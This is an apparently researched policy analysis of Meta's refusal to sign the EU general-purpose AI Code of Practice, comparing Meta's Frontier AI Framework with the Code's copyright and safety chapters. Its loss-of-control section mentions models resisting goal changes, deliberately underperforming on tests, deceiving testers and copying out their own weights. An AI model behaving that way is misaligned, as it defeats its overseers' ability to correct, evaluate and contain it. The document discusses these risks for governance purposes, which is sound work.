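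The rule on pirate sites is more debatable. Under the third draft published by the European Commission, companies would make "reasonable efforts" to avoid sites that courts or authorities recognised as piracy domains and that had no substantial legitimate use. According to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), the final rule covers sites that an EU or EEA court or authority has found to be "persistently and repeatedly infringing" on a commercial scale. That could include a site with plenty of lawful content. The Act does not mention a blacklist, but a company that trained on a site after a court had ruled against the site would have trouble claiming to have a serious copyright policy.

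The rule on outputs is the most significant addition in the chapter. The third draft asked for reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising protected works so much that it repeatedly reproduced them. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, observed that the final version no longer targets memorisation. Signatories must instead adopt "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce training content in an infringing way. A developer can do this without changing what the model has learned, for example by filtering its outputs. Filtering is less useful to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

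Article 53 requires a copyright policy, and one can argue that a policy needn't dictate safeguards in the product. The counterargument is that the policy must ensure compliance with all of copyright law, and an output can infringe copyright just as a training copy can. Bruegel (2025), an economic think tank in Brussels, considered the third draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright but accepted that models shouldn't directly reproduce protected works.

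The third draft would have extended the Act's requirements further by making companies that trained on datasets gathered by others make reasonable efforts to find out whether the original crawlers had followed robots.txt. The final copyright chapter omits this rule, which is why EPRS counts five measures instead of the draft's six.

Rights holders thought the draft Code conceded too much. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, from the Swedish group Rättighetsalliansen, objected that companies could scrape any pirate site that a court or authority hadn't yet recognised as one. This objection doesn't settle whether the Code goes beyond the Act, because the copyright chapter can give rights holders too little protection and still include commitments that the Act doesn't require of developers.

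### Legal uncertainty

The final text supports Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty better than his post did. Signatories must evaluate models and estimate risks with methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". In the third draft, a method was state of the art if the relevant industry consensus or AI Office guidance recognised it as such. The final definition mentions neither, so a company signing in 2025 couldn't know which methods the AI Office would expect in 2027.

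The safety chapter also has to be read in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", including guidance that doesn't exist yet. Model providers had complained about something similar in the second draft. Following the Code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could keep every commitment and still be found in breach of the Act.

Defenders of the Code answer that a voluntary text can't add legal duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety working groups described the chapter as one way of complying. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) likewise presented the Code as a tool rather than a source of new obligations. This is legally correct, because a company that finds a measure excessive can refuse to sign and will not be bound by it.

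Meta may feel the Code's effects even without signing it. The Dutch organisation ALLAI, in *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), called the Code the "default" means of demonstrating compliance, and a regulator with only one detailed text to consult will be tempted to judge every developer by it. This could happen in two ways under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and if most leading developers follow the Code, their practice may come to define the state of the art for the rest. Article 56, as it stood when Meta refused, also allowed the Commission to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" across the EU.

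This is a fair reason to worry about the Code's contents, but a poor reason not to sign it. If the Commission is going to hold every developer to the Code, a company gains little by staying outside and loses the benefits of signing. IAPP reported that the Commission promised signatories more legal certainty and a "reduced administrative burden". *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, similarly described the Code as a straightforward way to start complying. The Act's "state of the art" wording also applies to non-signatories, who have no agreed list of measures to point to.

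Signatories and non-signatories face different uncertainties. A non-signatory doesn't know what the Commission will accept, but it can defend its own reading of the Act in court without having promised anything more. A signatory has a clearer starting point but has committed to terms that may become more demanding. A company with a large legal department could sensibly prefer not to sign, while smaller companies have less reason to refuse.

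Even the benefit of signing the Code can be misread. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch (2025) read a presumption of conformity into Recital 117, which allows providers only to "rely on codes of practice". Kaplan could have cited such confusion as an example, but it lies more in commentary on the Code than in the Code itself.

### The adequacy assessment

The Commission found in its opinion of 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reported. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission also concluded that the Code contributes to the proper application of the Act, and left the text open to later monitoring and adaptation. The AI Board was to issue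 its own assessment.

These findings do little to answer Kaplan's objection. The test in Article 56 is whether a code covers the obligations in the Act, so a code could pass and still contain measures that the Act doesn't require. The finding that the Code contributes to the Act's proper application is more relevant, but the Commission was judging a text whose drafting its own AI Office had organised. A court would be a more independent judge of whether the Code's interpretation of the Act is correct.

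### Why refuse all three chapters?

The disputed measures are in the safety and copyright chapters. The transparency chapter follows Article 53 closely, and by the third draft the experts had limited what the AI Office could request under it. The Office had to state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what was strictly necessary. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as "three separately authored chapters", so a company could sign the transparency chapter without endorsing the others.

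A company might still refuse the whole Code because it thinks that signing any part would lend authority to a process that had overstepped the Act. It might also see little benefit in signing the least demanding chapter when it would still have to prove its compliance on safety by other means. Meta was also campaigning for a pause in the Act, and a partial signature would have made a pause slightly harder to argue for.

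All of these are coherent, but none depends on whether a particular measure exceeds Article 55. The external evaluation rule gives Meta a defensible legal reason to refuse the safety chapter, and the rule on outputs gives it a weaker one to refuse the copyright chapter. Its refusal of the transparency chapter makes sense only if Meta objected to the Code as a whole or saw some tactical advantage in staying out of it.

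## What Meta's Frontier AI Framework contained in July 2025

When Meta refused to sign the Code, it already had a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework. In it, Meta promised not to release a model that gave an attacker significant help towards a catastrophe, and to stop developing a model that made such an attack possible if it couldn't reduce the risk. But Meta defined the conditions for stopping narrowly, and its own managers would decide whether a model met them.

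### Origin and scope

The framework came out of an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen organisations, including Meta, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it, the organisation would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model.

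Version 1.1, which Meta (2025) described as a first iteration, was in force when Meta refused the Code. It dates from 3 February 2025, a week before the Seoul deadline and a day before Kaplan said in Brussels that the draft Code was unworkable. So Meta was willing to make voluntary safety promises to governments. Unlike the Code, the Seoul commitments let each company write its own rules without a regulator checking them.

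The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reviewed the results that month and concluded that ten of the 16 signatories, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

Meta limited the framework to its most advanced future models but defined them inconsistently. The scope section included models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the glossary included only models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, a new Llama model that only matched the best rival would fall outside the framework.

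Meta also stated that the framework did not include every risk the company assessed or every evaluation it ran. If a risk is missing from the document, Meta had made no public promise about it but may still have assessed it.

### Choosing the outcomes

Meta set its thresholds by starting from the disasters it wanted to prevent and working backwards, whereas many developers define theirs by what a model can do. It chose this approach because the same capability can serve good or bad ends and because the list of disasters changes more slowly than the technology. Meta also calls its limits "risk thresholds", and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes Meta's framework from the others it discusses for that reason.

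An outcome had to pass four tests to be included:

- **Plausible.** Meta had to be able to identify a causal path to the outcome and at least one scenario along it that testers could simulate.
- **Catastrophic.** The harm had to be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Existing tools and resources must not already allow the outcome at the scale, at the cost or by the kind of attacker described.
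- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The catastrophic effects had to follow immediately, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy existed.

Six outcomes passed, three of which concerned cybersecurity: a fully automated break-in at a company that follows best security practice, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from long-running scams. The other three concerned chemical and biological weapons: people with low or moderate skills gaining access to known weapons of medium impact, highly skilled groups obtaining high-impact biological weapons, and such groups developing new kinds. Meta stressed that these outcomes did not describe what its models could do at the time.

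Meta had some room for judgement in applying the tests. It included scams even though they already exist, and so are "net new" only at a lower cost or larger scale, and their losses build up gradually.

The framework left out nuclear and radiological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. In every scenario it included, a human attacker misuses the model. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a critique published the week Meta released the framework, called it strange to ignore the risks of AI agents when experts expected agents to be a major trend that year. Meta said it kept the list short to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks". It acknowledged that a model might deceive its testers, but only as something that could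 make test results unreliable. Meta added loss of control as a third risk area in the framework's second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026).

Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a more basic objection to the plausibility test in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, pointing out that failing to identify a path to a disaster doesn't show that no path exists. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but their objection doesn't depend on that expectation. A company can reasonably treat a failed search as some evidence of safety, but Meta went further and left the outcome out of its framework altogether.

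Meta did promise periodic workshops to look for new outcomes and scenarios, possibly in "entirely novel risk domains". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, considered Meta's risk modelling the best among the twelve companies they studied, and singled out its recognition that AI might cause harms nobody had foreseen. This answers part of the objection, but Meta would still have to identify a new risk before the framework gave it any reason to slow down.

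### From threat scenarios to tests

Before training a model, Meta would forecast its capabilities, uses and computing needs and choose a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta or other companies. If Meta expected the new model to go well beyond the frontier, it would look for new threats in advance. Otherwise, it would use the reference class to estimate what to expect during training and which evaluations and safeguards might be appropriate.

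Each catastrophic outcome had at least one threat scenario, which described how a particular kind of attacker might use the model. A scenario covered only an essential part of the path to the outcome. Meta reasoned that if its model couldn't enable an attacker to complete that part, nobody could use the model to bring about the outcome. This reasoning holds only if the attacker can't reach the outcome without completing the part Meta tested.

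Meta used its scenarios to derive "enabling capabilities", the things a model would have to do well for an attack to work. In the scenario for software flaws, the model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more on average, for far less than such services cost on the black market. The capability to test for was reliably finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in real, complex code. Examples for the weapons scenarios included expert scientific knowledge and the ability to explain it to non-experts. Meta didn't publish the detailed steps of any scenario, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency against security.

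Meta would start by testing a first checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. If the model wasn't good enough at the enabling capabilities, Meta would continue training and monitoring it. If it was, Meta would test whether the model could enable the scenario itself. It might also run an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. Testers would give the model the kinds of tools an attacker might add, and could allow for obstacles such as the cost of an attack or the need for a laboratory. Meta would typically repeat the tests near the end of training.

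The Center for AI Policy objected that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities to reach a threshold, so a model that helped with only one important step would fall below it. This is a fair description of Meta's most serious category but not of the whole framework, because a model could reach the category below by significantly improving an attacker's performance on key tasks. Even so, Meta said only that deeper testing "may include" uplift studies, and without such a study Meta could easily miss partial help from a model.

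Meta set no numerical cutoffs for enabling capabilities or uplift. It explained in footnotes that evaluation science did not yet support definitive numbers, so experts would weigh the evidence and senior managers would approve the result. The Midas Project called the thresholds of all the companies it reviewed vague, but Stelling and colleagues thought Meta's were more clearly quantitative than most. Both descriptions fit because Meta put a figure such as a month of expert work into a scenario, but gave outsiders no way to calculate whether a model had reached it. The Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but under Meta's framework mainly people inside Meta could do so.

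### The three thresholds

After testing, Meta would assign the model to one of three levels.

| Level | Condition | Security | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and release plan |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable any scenario | Only a core research team has access; protections against hacking and theft | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
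| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Only a small number of experts have access; protections against hacking and theft, with a qualification | Stop development |

There was no "low" level, so Meta never classed a frontier model as free of risk.

Meta had built much of its reputation in AI on releasing models openly, but in the framework it accepted that it should withhold some of them. The Center for AI Policy called this a "refreshing concession", though it added that Meta had already promised in Seoul to set such limits. Meta had therefore made open release conditional on a safety assessment five months before it refused the Code. The argument that it refused in order to protect open release has to rest on objections to the Code's particular conditions or to who would enforce them.

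At the critical level, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The technical limit is reasonable, since nobody can promise the impossible, but the commercial one would allow Meta to give a model less protection because more would cost too much. The security measures at the high level have no such qualification, which is odd because the models at the critical level are the most dangerous.

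### What "uniquely enable" requires

The critical threshold depends on the word "uniquely". The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. The glossary contains a partial answer. A model reaches the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". So even a model that helps attackers a lot isn't critical if they could carry out the scenario with something else.

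Suppose that criminals can already use another company's model to automate a break-in from start to finish, and that they succeed one time in ten. Meta then trains a model that succeeds five times in ten. Meta could still go on developing its model, because the criminals could have carried out the scenario without it, so the model doesn't uniquely enable the scenario.

It is less clear whether Meta could release the model. Five times as many successful attacks is surely significant uplift, which points to the high level. But Meta defined that level as covering models that do not enable any scenario, and this one does. Read literally, the definitions don't cover models that enable an attack but aren't the only ones that do. I expect a sensible reviewer would put the model in the high category and withhold it.

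The result changes if the other company's model also succeeds five times in ten. Meta measured uplift against what people could do with existing resources, including existing AI models. The new model adds nothing to what people can already do with the other company's model, so its risk is moderate and Meta may release it.

One reasonable argument for measuring risk this way is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but still deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. Meta said it wanted to avoid exaggerating a model's risk just because the model had a particular capability.

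Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of models could each add too little to count as significant but together add a great deal. Two companies with equally dangerous models could also each cite the other's to argue that its own adds little. The comparison is especially difficult for a company that publishes weights, because a rival's model may have filters and account bans that a downloadable model lacks. A fair uplift study would give the comparison group the rival's model with those restrictions in place, so that the results reflect the difference. Meta didn't specify in the framework how it would handle this.

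### Stopping development

If a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and try to reduce the risk to moderate. Because a scenario covered only part of the path to a catastrophe, Meta would also check whether an attacker still faced another barrier. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, after which the model could drop to the high risk level. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had adequate safeguards.

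The second look means Meta could restart development by revising the framework in the middle of an assessment, based on its own judgement that a barrier would hold. The loophole is limited, because Meta still can't release a model at the high level to the public.

The condition that Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context" gave it another way to continue development. A model too dangerous to publish might be acceptable inside a closed product with strict filters, so Meta could avoid the critical level by planning a narrower release. This approach is sensible for misuse, since an attacker needs access to the model. A narrower release would offer much less protection against a model that caused harm while still inside the company, a danger the framework didn't cover.

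Even critics gave Meta credit for promising to halt development. Collman and colleagues began their comments on Meta with this promise before turning to the qualifications. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta was the only one of the twelve companies with both a clear commitment to halt development and a clear process for deciding when to do so.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

The research or product teams, joined "as needed" by reviewers from other disciplines, would review the risk that remained after mitigation. A leadership team would then ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta didn't name the team's members or their positions, and it didn't give the board or anyone outside the company a vote. The framework mentioned outside experts at several stages, but usually with a phrase such as "where appropriate", which let Meta decide whether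 to involve them. Stelling and colleagues listed governance and the lack of third-party involvement among the framework's main weaknesses.

Below the critical level, Meta would weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to develop and release it. Meta acknowledged that both are hard to measure and that judging benefits is somewhat subjective, and it gave no method for comparing them. Weighing benefits seems to conflict with the unconditional instruction not to release a model at the high level. The two are compatible if benefits affect only how Meta develops such a model and which safeguards it chooses, but Meta didn't say so.

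In its newsroom announcement, Meta (2025) wrote that the framework "guides our consideration of risk in our model-release decisions". This wording is looser than the framework's own promises to stop development and withhold models, which use the word "will".

### Open release

Meta said it intended to continue releasing models openly, under the framework's procedures. It argued that publication lets outside researchers examine a model and improve everyone's understanding of its risks. This is true, but researchers can do most of that work only after the release, when Meta can no longer take the model back.

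Meta's examples of safeguards included several that work poorly once people can download a model, such as fine-tuning, filters against misuse, and blocking users in certain places. Collman and colleagues noted that safety fine-tuning is easy to remove, and concluded that a company that publishes a model's weights has in effect also published a version without the safety training.

Meta had partly allowed for this by promising to test each model as it planned to release it, with the tools an attacker might add. Taking that promise seriously would mean removing the safety training before testing. But Meta referred to tools in the "current ecosystem", and a published model stays available as tools improve. Meta also listed better ways of monitoring open models after release as a subject for future research, so it knew it couldn't yet monitor them well.

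### Changing the rules

Meta reserved the right to add, change or remove outcomes and scenarios as the technology and its own understanding developed. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a young field, and the Seoul commitments allowed it if companies publicly explained their changes. But the "net new" test could weaken the framework over time. Once attackers can bring about an outcome with existing tools, it is no longer net new and Meta could drop it from the list, so the framework might stop covering some dangers as they became more common.

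In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep these promises. Meta would have broken them by releasing a model that belonged at the high level, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding out, because Meta itself did the testing, set the standard and assigned the level.

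## What the Code's safety chapter would have added

Meta's framework already covered a good part of the safety chapter. Meta had promised to work out how its models might help someone cause a catastrophe, to test for that, and to hold back a model that helped too much. If Meta had signed, it would have had two more kinds of risk to test for. Independent evaluators would also have tested the model, and the AI Office would have read Meta's reasons for a release and heard about serious incidents.

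The chapter is relevant to Meta even though it refused to sign, because non-signatories still have to satisfy the Commission. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

The table compares the ten commitments in the final text, written by Samwald and colleagues, with version 1.1 of Meta's framework. "Present" means that Meta promised, in substance, everything the commitment requires. "Partial" means that it promised only some of this. "Absent" means that it promised nothing that would serve the commitment's main purpose. Meta left out some risks altogether, which counts against it only under risk identification, because otherwise one omission would lower nearly every verdict.

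| Commitment | What it requires | What Meta's framework had | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | A state-of-the-art framework, a review at least every 12 months, a full copy for the AI Office | A published framework that Meta expected to update, with no review date | Partial |
| 2. Risk identification | Four specified risks, a search for others, scenarios for each | Scenarios for cyber, chemical and biological risks; workshops to find new ones | Partial |
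| 3. Risk analysis | Tests by the company and outside evaluators, risk modelling, risk estimates, monitoring after release | Tests and threat modelling; outside experts where Meta saw fit | Partial |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Measurable tiers and a safety margin; proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Three thresholds, with rules for withholding a model or stopping work; no stated margin | Partial |
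| 5. Safety mitigations | Safeguards that suit the release plan and withstand attack | Safeguards chosen to suit the release plan; tests with tools an attacker might add | Present |
| 6. Security | A goal naming the attackers to keep out, and measures to meet it | Restricted access and protection against theft; no named attackers | Partial |
| 7. Model Report | A report justifying the release, delivered to the AI Office | Model cards and research papers for the public | Absent |
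| 8. Responsibility | Defined roles for managing, monitoring and checking risk; resources; a healthy risk culture | Review by teams and a decision by a leadership team | Partial |
| 9. Serious incidents | Reports to the AI Office by fixed deadlines | No reporting process | Absent |
| 10. Records and publication | Records kept for ten years; public summaries where necessary | The full framework and model cards; no period for keeping records | Partial |

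The verdict on safety mitigations was the hardest to decide. Meta explicitly promised to attack its safeguards only for models it was not considering for external release. For the others, it promised to check that the risk would stay within its thresholds after release. A model with weak safeguards should fail that check, but a stricter reader could fairly mark this commitment as partial.

A company may also do more or less than its written policy describes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who scored the frameworks of twelve companies, warn about both possibilities. They point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Meta called its framework one component of a wider governance programme, so it may have had incident procedures or internal audits that it didn't describe there. The verdicts therefore apply to Meta's public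 promises.

### Where Meta already matched the chapter

Meta starts from a catastrophe and works back to threat scenarios. This is close to what the chapter calls systemic risk modelling, which means setting out the pathways by which a risk could materialise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the best score of the twelve, and 21% overall, which put it fourth. They took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score can still be the highest in the group.

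The two documents also agree on how rigorous testing should be. Under the chapter, testers must match the efforts of a realistic attacker, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it extra tools. Meta had promised to take into account the tools an attacker might use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave Meta 63% for its plans to find and deal with new risks after release, again the top score, but noted that it hadn't said how often it would hold its workshops on new threats.

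Meta's framework went further than the chapter in one respect, by covering models that the company deployed only internally. Henry Papadatos, one of the researchers behind the twelve-company study, argues in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the Code leaves out models used only for internal research because the Act regulates only those placed on the EU market. He calls this a crucial gap, since a company could lose control of a model it never releases. But Meta's framework didn't cover that kind of accident either.

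### How much was already industry practice

Many of the chapter's measures had precedents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages relevant to each measure in the third draft's 16 safety commitments. The passages came from the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Meta. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

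This makes it harder to argue that the draft was generally unworkable, but it reveals little about Meta. The headline count combines precedents from all the companies, so a measure with five precedents may have had none from Meta. A passage can also be relevant to a measure without satisfying it, and Stelling, Yang and colleagues stress that they were not judging legal compliance.

Their results only partly apply to the final Code. The experts revised the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* once more, changing several measures, including those on whistleblowers and on updating Model Reports. A company that matched a measure in the draft could therefore fall short of the final text or exceed it.

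### Loss of control and manipulation

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Meta's threat scenarios all involved an attacker, so its tests would measure what a model could help an attacker do. To assess loss of control, Meta would also have had to measure what a model tends to do on its own, such as resisting changes to its goals or deliberately doing badly on a test. Testers must use methods that make such deception less likely to succeed.

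The requirement also covers security. The chapter counts AI models as possible insider threats, and signatories must reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company, for instance by running it in an isolated environment. Meta had made only a small start on this. It recognised that a model might deceive its testers, and it planned to take into account that automated AI research could make a model more capable.

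Hardly any AI company had good safeguards against loss of control in 2025. In the study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, the median score for these safeguards was 6%, and Meta scored 8%. According to AI Frontiers, no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks the Code specifies, and Anthropic's didn't address manipulation at all. Signing would therefore have meant a lot of new work for Meta, but its competitors faced much of it too.

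The chapter's fourth specified risk is harmful manipulation. The drafters were particularly worried about long conversations in which people don't notice that a model is influencing them. Meta's framework omits this risk, which is awkward because Meta builds its models into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta may have left manipulation out because opinions shift gradually, while its framework covered only harms that were immediate or impossible to remedy. This is a guess, because Meta published its tests for including a risk but didn't explain how the excluded risks failed them.

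Even a signatory that finds little risk of manipulation must explain why in its report to the AI Office. The same goes for nuclear and radiological weapons, which Meta had also left out.

### Criteria for acceptable risk

For each of the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then justify their belief that these tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

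Meta had risk tiers, but it left its experts and managers to decide what counted as "significant uplift". Stelling, Murray and colleagues praised Meta's thresholds as relatively quantitative, but gave it 0% for numerical thresholds in their detailed scores. The chapter requires measurable tiers, but they don't have to be numerical, so Meta could have argued that an uplift study measures its tiers well enough.

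Meta had no stated safety margin. Signatories must set one that allows for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that attackers get round its safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it helps novices complete 40% of a set of laboratory tasks, and its new model scores 36%. The model would pass without a margin, but if the company's earlier models typically gained five points from better tools after release, allowing for that gain alone would raise the score to 41% and the model would fail.

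Meta might have been able to keep measuring a model against what attackers could already do, because the chapter lists the capabilities of other models on the market among the information a company can use. But Meta would have had to explain in writing why the overall risk remains acceptable when a model adds only a little to an already dangerous situation.

The chapter would have required Meta to estimate the probability and severity of harm. AI Frontiers considers this a major advance because companies usually estimate only what a model can do. The change may be small in practice, since the chapter accepts a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical" as an estimate, and Meta already used both words as labels.

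Signatories also have to forecast when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far, and state their assumptions. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Meta's framework contained no such forecast. This information would be commercially sensitive for any developer.

### Outside evaluators

A signatory must have both its own staff and independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is about as safe as one that already counts as safe, or the signatory searches early and finds nobody qualified. Under the first exception, any model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the comparison if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Meta could have used its existing Llama models this way, and a successor that scored no higher on the relevant benchmarks might have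 needed no outside evaluation, though a frontier model would have needed one.

The second exception gives a company some room to search half-heartedly, but the company must justify relying on it in its report to the AI Office.

Under the terms Samwald and colleagues set out, 20 business days is an appropriate time for evaluating most risks. Where appropriate, the evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who study the model after release and follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

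Meta had promised to involve outside experts "when appropriate". Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave it 0% for outside review of its testing methods and 10% for letting others repeat its tests. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so this part of the chapter would have been new to them.

### The Model Report

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. In it, the company explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it used, who made the decision and what could make the reasoning fail. The report also contains the results of every evaluation relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. Random selection keeps the company from picking flattering examples.

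Other parts of the report concern the company's business as much as the model's safety. The company must supply the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ. The AI Office receives all this unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, and must keep it confidential.

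A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report at once. It doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model. The AI Office could use its powers under the Act to intervene, but the chapter itself gives it no veto.

Meta planned to keep publishing model cards and research papers, which can contain many of the same test results. Meta chose what to include, and its framework didn't require it to explain a release decision to anyone outside the company.

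### Security of model weights

Under the chapter, a company must state whom it intends to keep away from its unreleased weights. This must include insiders and an outside group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for attacks. The chapter then lists security measures, including a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff and regular attempts to break into the company's own systems. The company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

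Meta had promised restricted access and protection against theft for its more dangerous models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave Meta 75% for linking security to risk levels but only 10% for describing the measures. An outsider couldn't tell whether Meta was preparing to stop amateur hackers or foreign intelligence services.

This gap matters mainly for models that Meta withholds or has yet to release. The commitment ends when a company publishes a model's weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

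### Serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying itself out | 5 days |
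| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has to report an incident even if it only suspects a link between its model and the harm, provided the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it, but the analysis of causes can come later. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the case, and sends a final report within 60 days of doing so.

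Meta mentioned "response protocols" among its safeguards but described no process for reporting an incident to an authority. Article 55 itself, not just the Code, requires incident reports, so the framework alone couldn't have served as Meta's alternative adequate means of compliance. The omission doesn't show that Meta meant to ignore the law, because it had written the framework months before that duty applied.

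### Responsibility and staff who raise concerns

Signatories must assign responsibility for managing risk, monitoring how well this works, overseeing it and providing assurance about it. A company meets the requirement if, among other things, a board committee oversees the process and at least one senior executive who doesn't run research or products monitors it. This is meant to separate the person who wants to ship the model from the person who checks whether it is safe. A company can choose a different structure if it covers the same responsibilities.

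Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave Meta 75% for its clear procedure for deciding on a release, but 0% each for a dedicated risk executive, internal audit and board oversight. A company as large as Meta probably has auditors and board committees that could do this work, so these would have been among the easier gaps to close.

The chapter gives limited protection to staff who raise concerns. Signatories must promote a healthy risk culture, and the text gives examples of indicators: telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. A company could miss one of these and still argue that its culture was healthy. Meta's framework had nothing on the subject, and five of the other eleven companies also scored 0% for it. A separate EU directive protects whistleblowers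 whether or not a company signs the Code.

### Monitoring and publication

Meta had said it would observe its models in use and revise its framework in response, but gave no methods or timetable. Signatories must monitor each model until they retire it, and must consider eleven example methods for doing so. Several of these don't require seeing what users type, such as paying people who find flaws, or searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A company that builds its model into its own products must monitor it there too, which for Meta would include its social media apps.

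Meta had already published its entire framework, so the chapter's conditional duty to publish could have added at most a public summary of each Model Report. A good model card might have provided nearly the same information.

### One model under both documents

Suppose Meta had signed and plans to release a new frontier model in the EU on 1 June 2026. It runs an uplift study on one of its biological scenarios, in which people with little training carry out difficult laboratory procedures. On harmless stand-in tasks, volunteers with the internet and existing AI models complete 20% of the steps, compared with 35% for volunteers who also have the new model. Nobody in either group could carry out the whole scenario. These figures are invented to illustrate a model that helps substantially but falls well short of uniquely enabling an attack.

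Under Meta's framework, the model counts as high risk if senior managers agree that 15 percentage points is significant. Meta would then withhold it and add safeguards. Suppose volunteers using the safer version complete 22% of the steps, and the managers now consider the risk moderate and want to release the model.

| | Meta's framework | The safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Senior managers judge the uplift and a leadership team approves the release | Meta, applying criteria it has already sent to the AI Office, plus a safety margin |
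| What Meta writes down | An internal assessment of the safeguards and the remaining risk | A Model Report with the test results, the reasons for release and what would undermine them |
| Who outside Meta learns of the 35% result | Experts whom Meta chooses to consult, and the public if Meta includes it in a model card | The AI Office, and independent evaluators if Meta can find qualified ones; perhaps the public, in summary |
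| When | No fixed time | Evaluators during their tests, from about 4 May; the AI Office by 1 June, or by 22 June if it accepts an interim report first |

Meta makes the decision in both columns. As a signatory, though, it would have had to set its criteria by 18 May, two weeks before release, and send them to the AI Office within five business days. If it decided after seeing the 35% that such a result was acceptable after all, it would have to change its framework, record the reason in a changelog and send the AI Office the new version. Under its own framework, Meta's managers could decide that 15 points wasn't significant, and nobody outside the company would know the question had come up.

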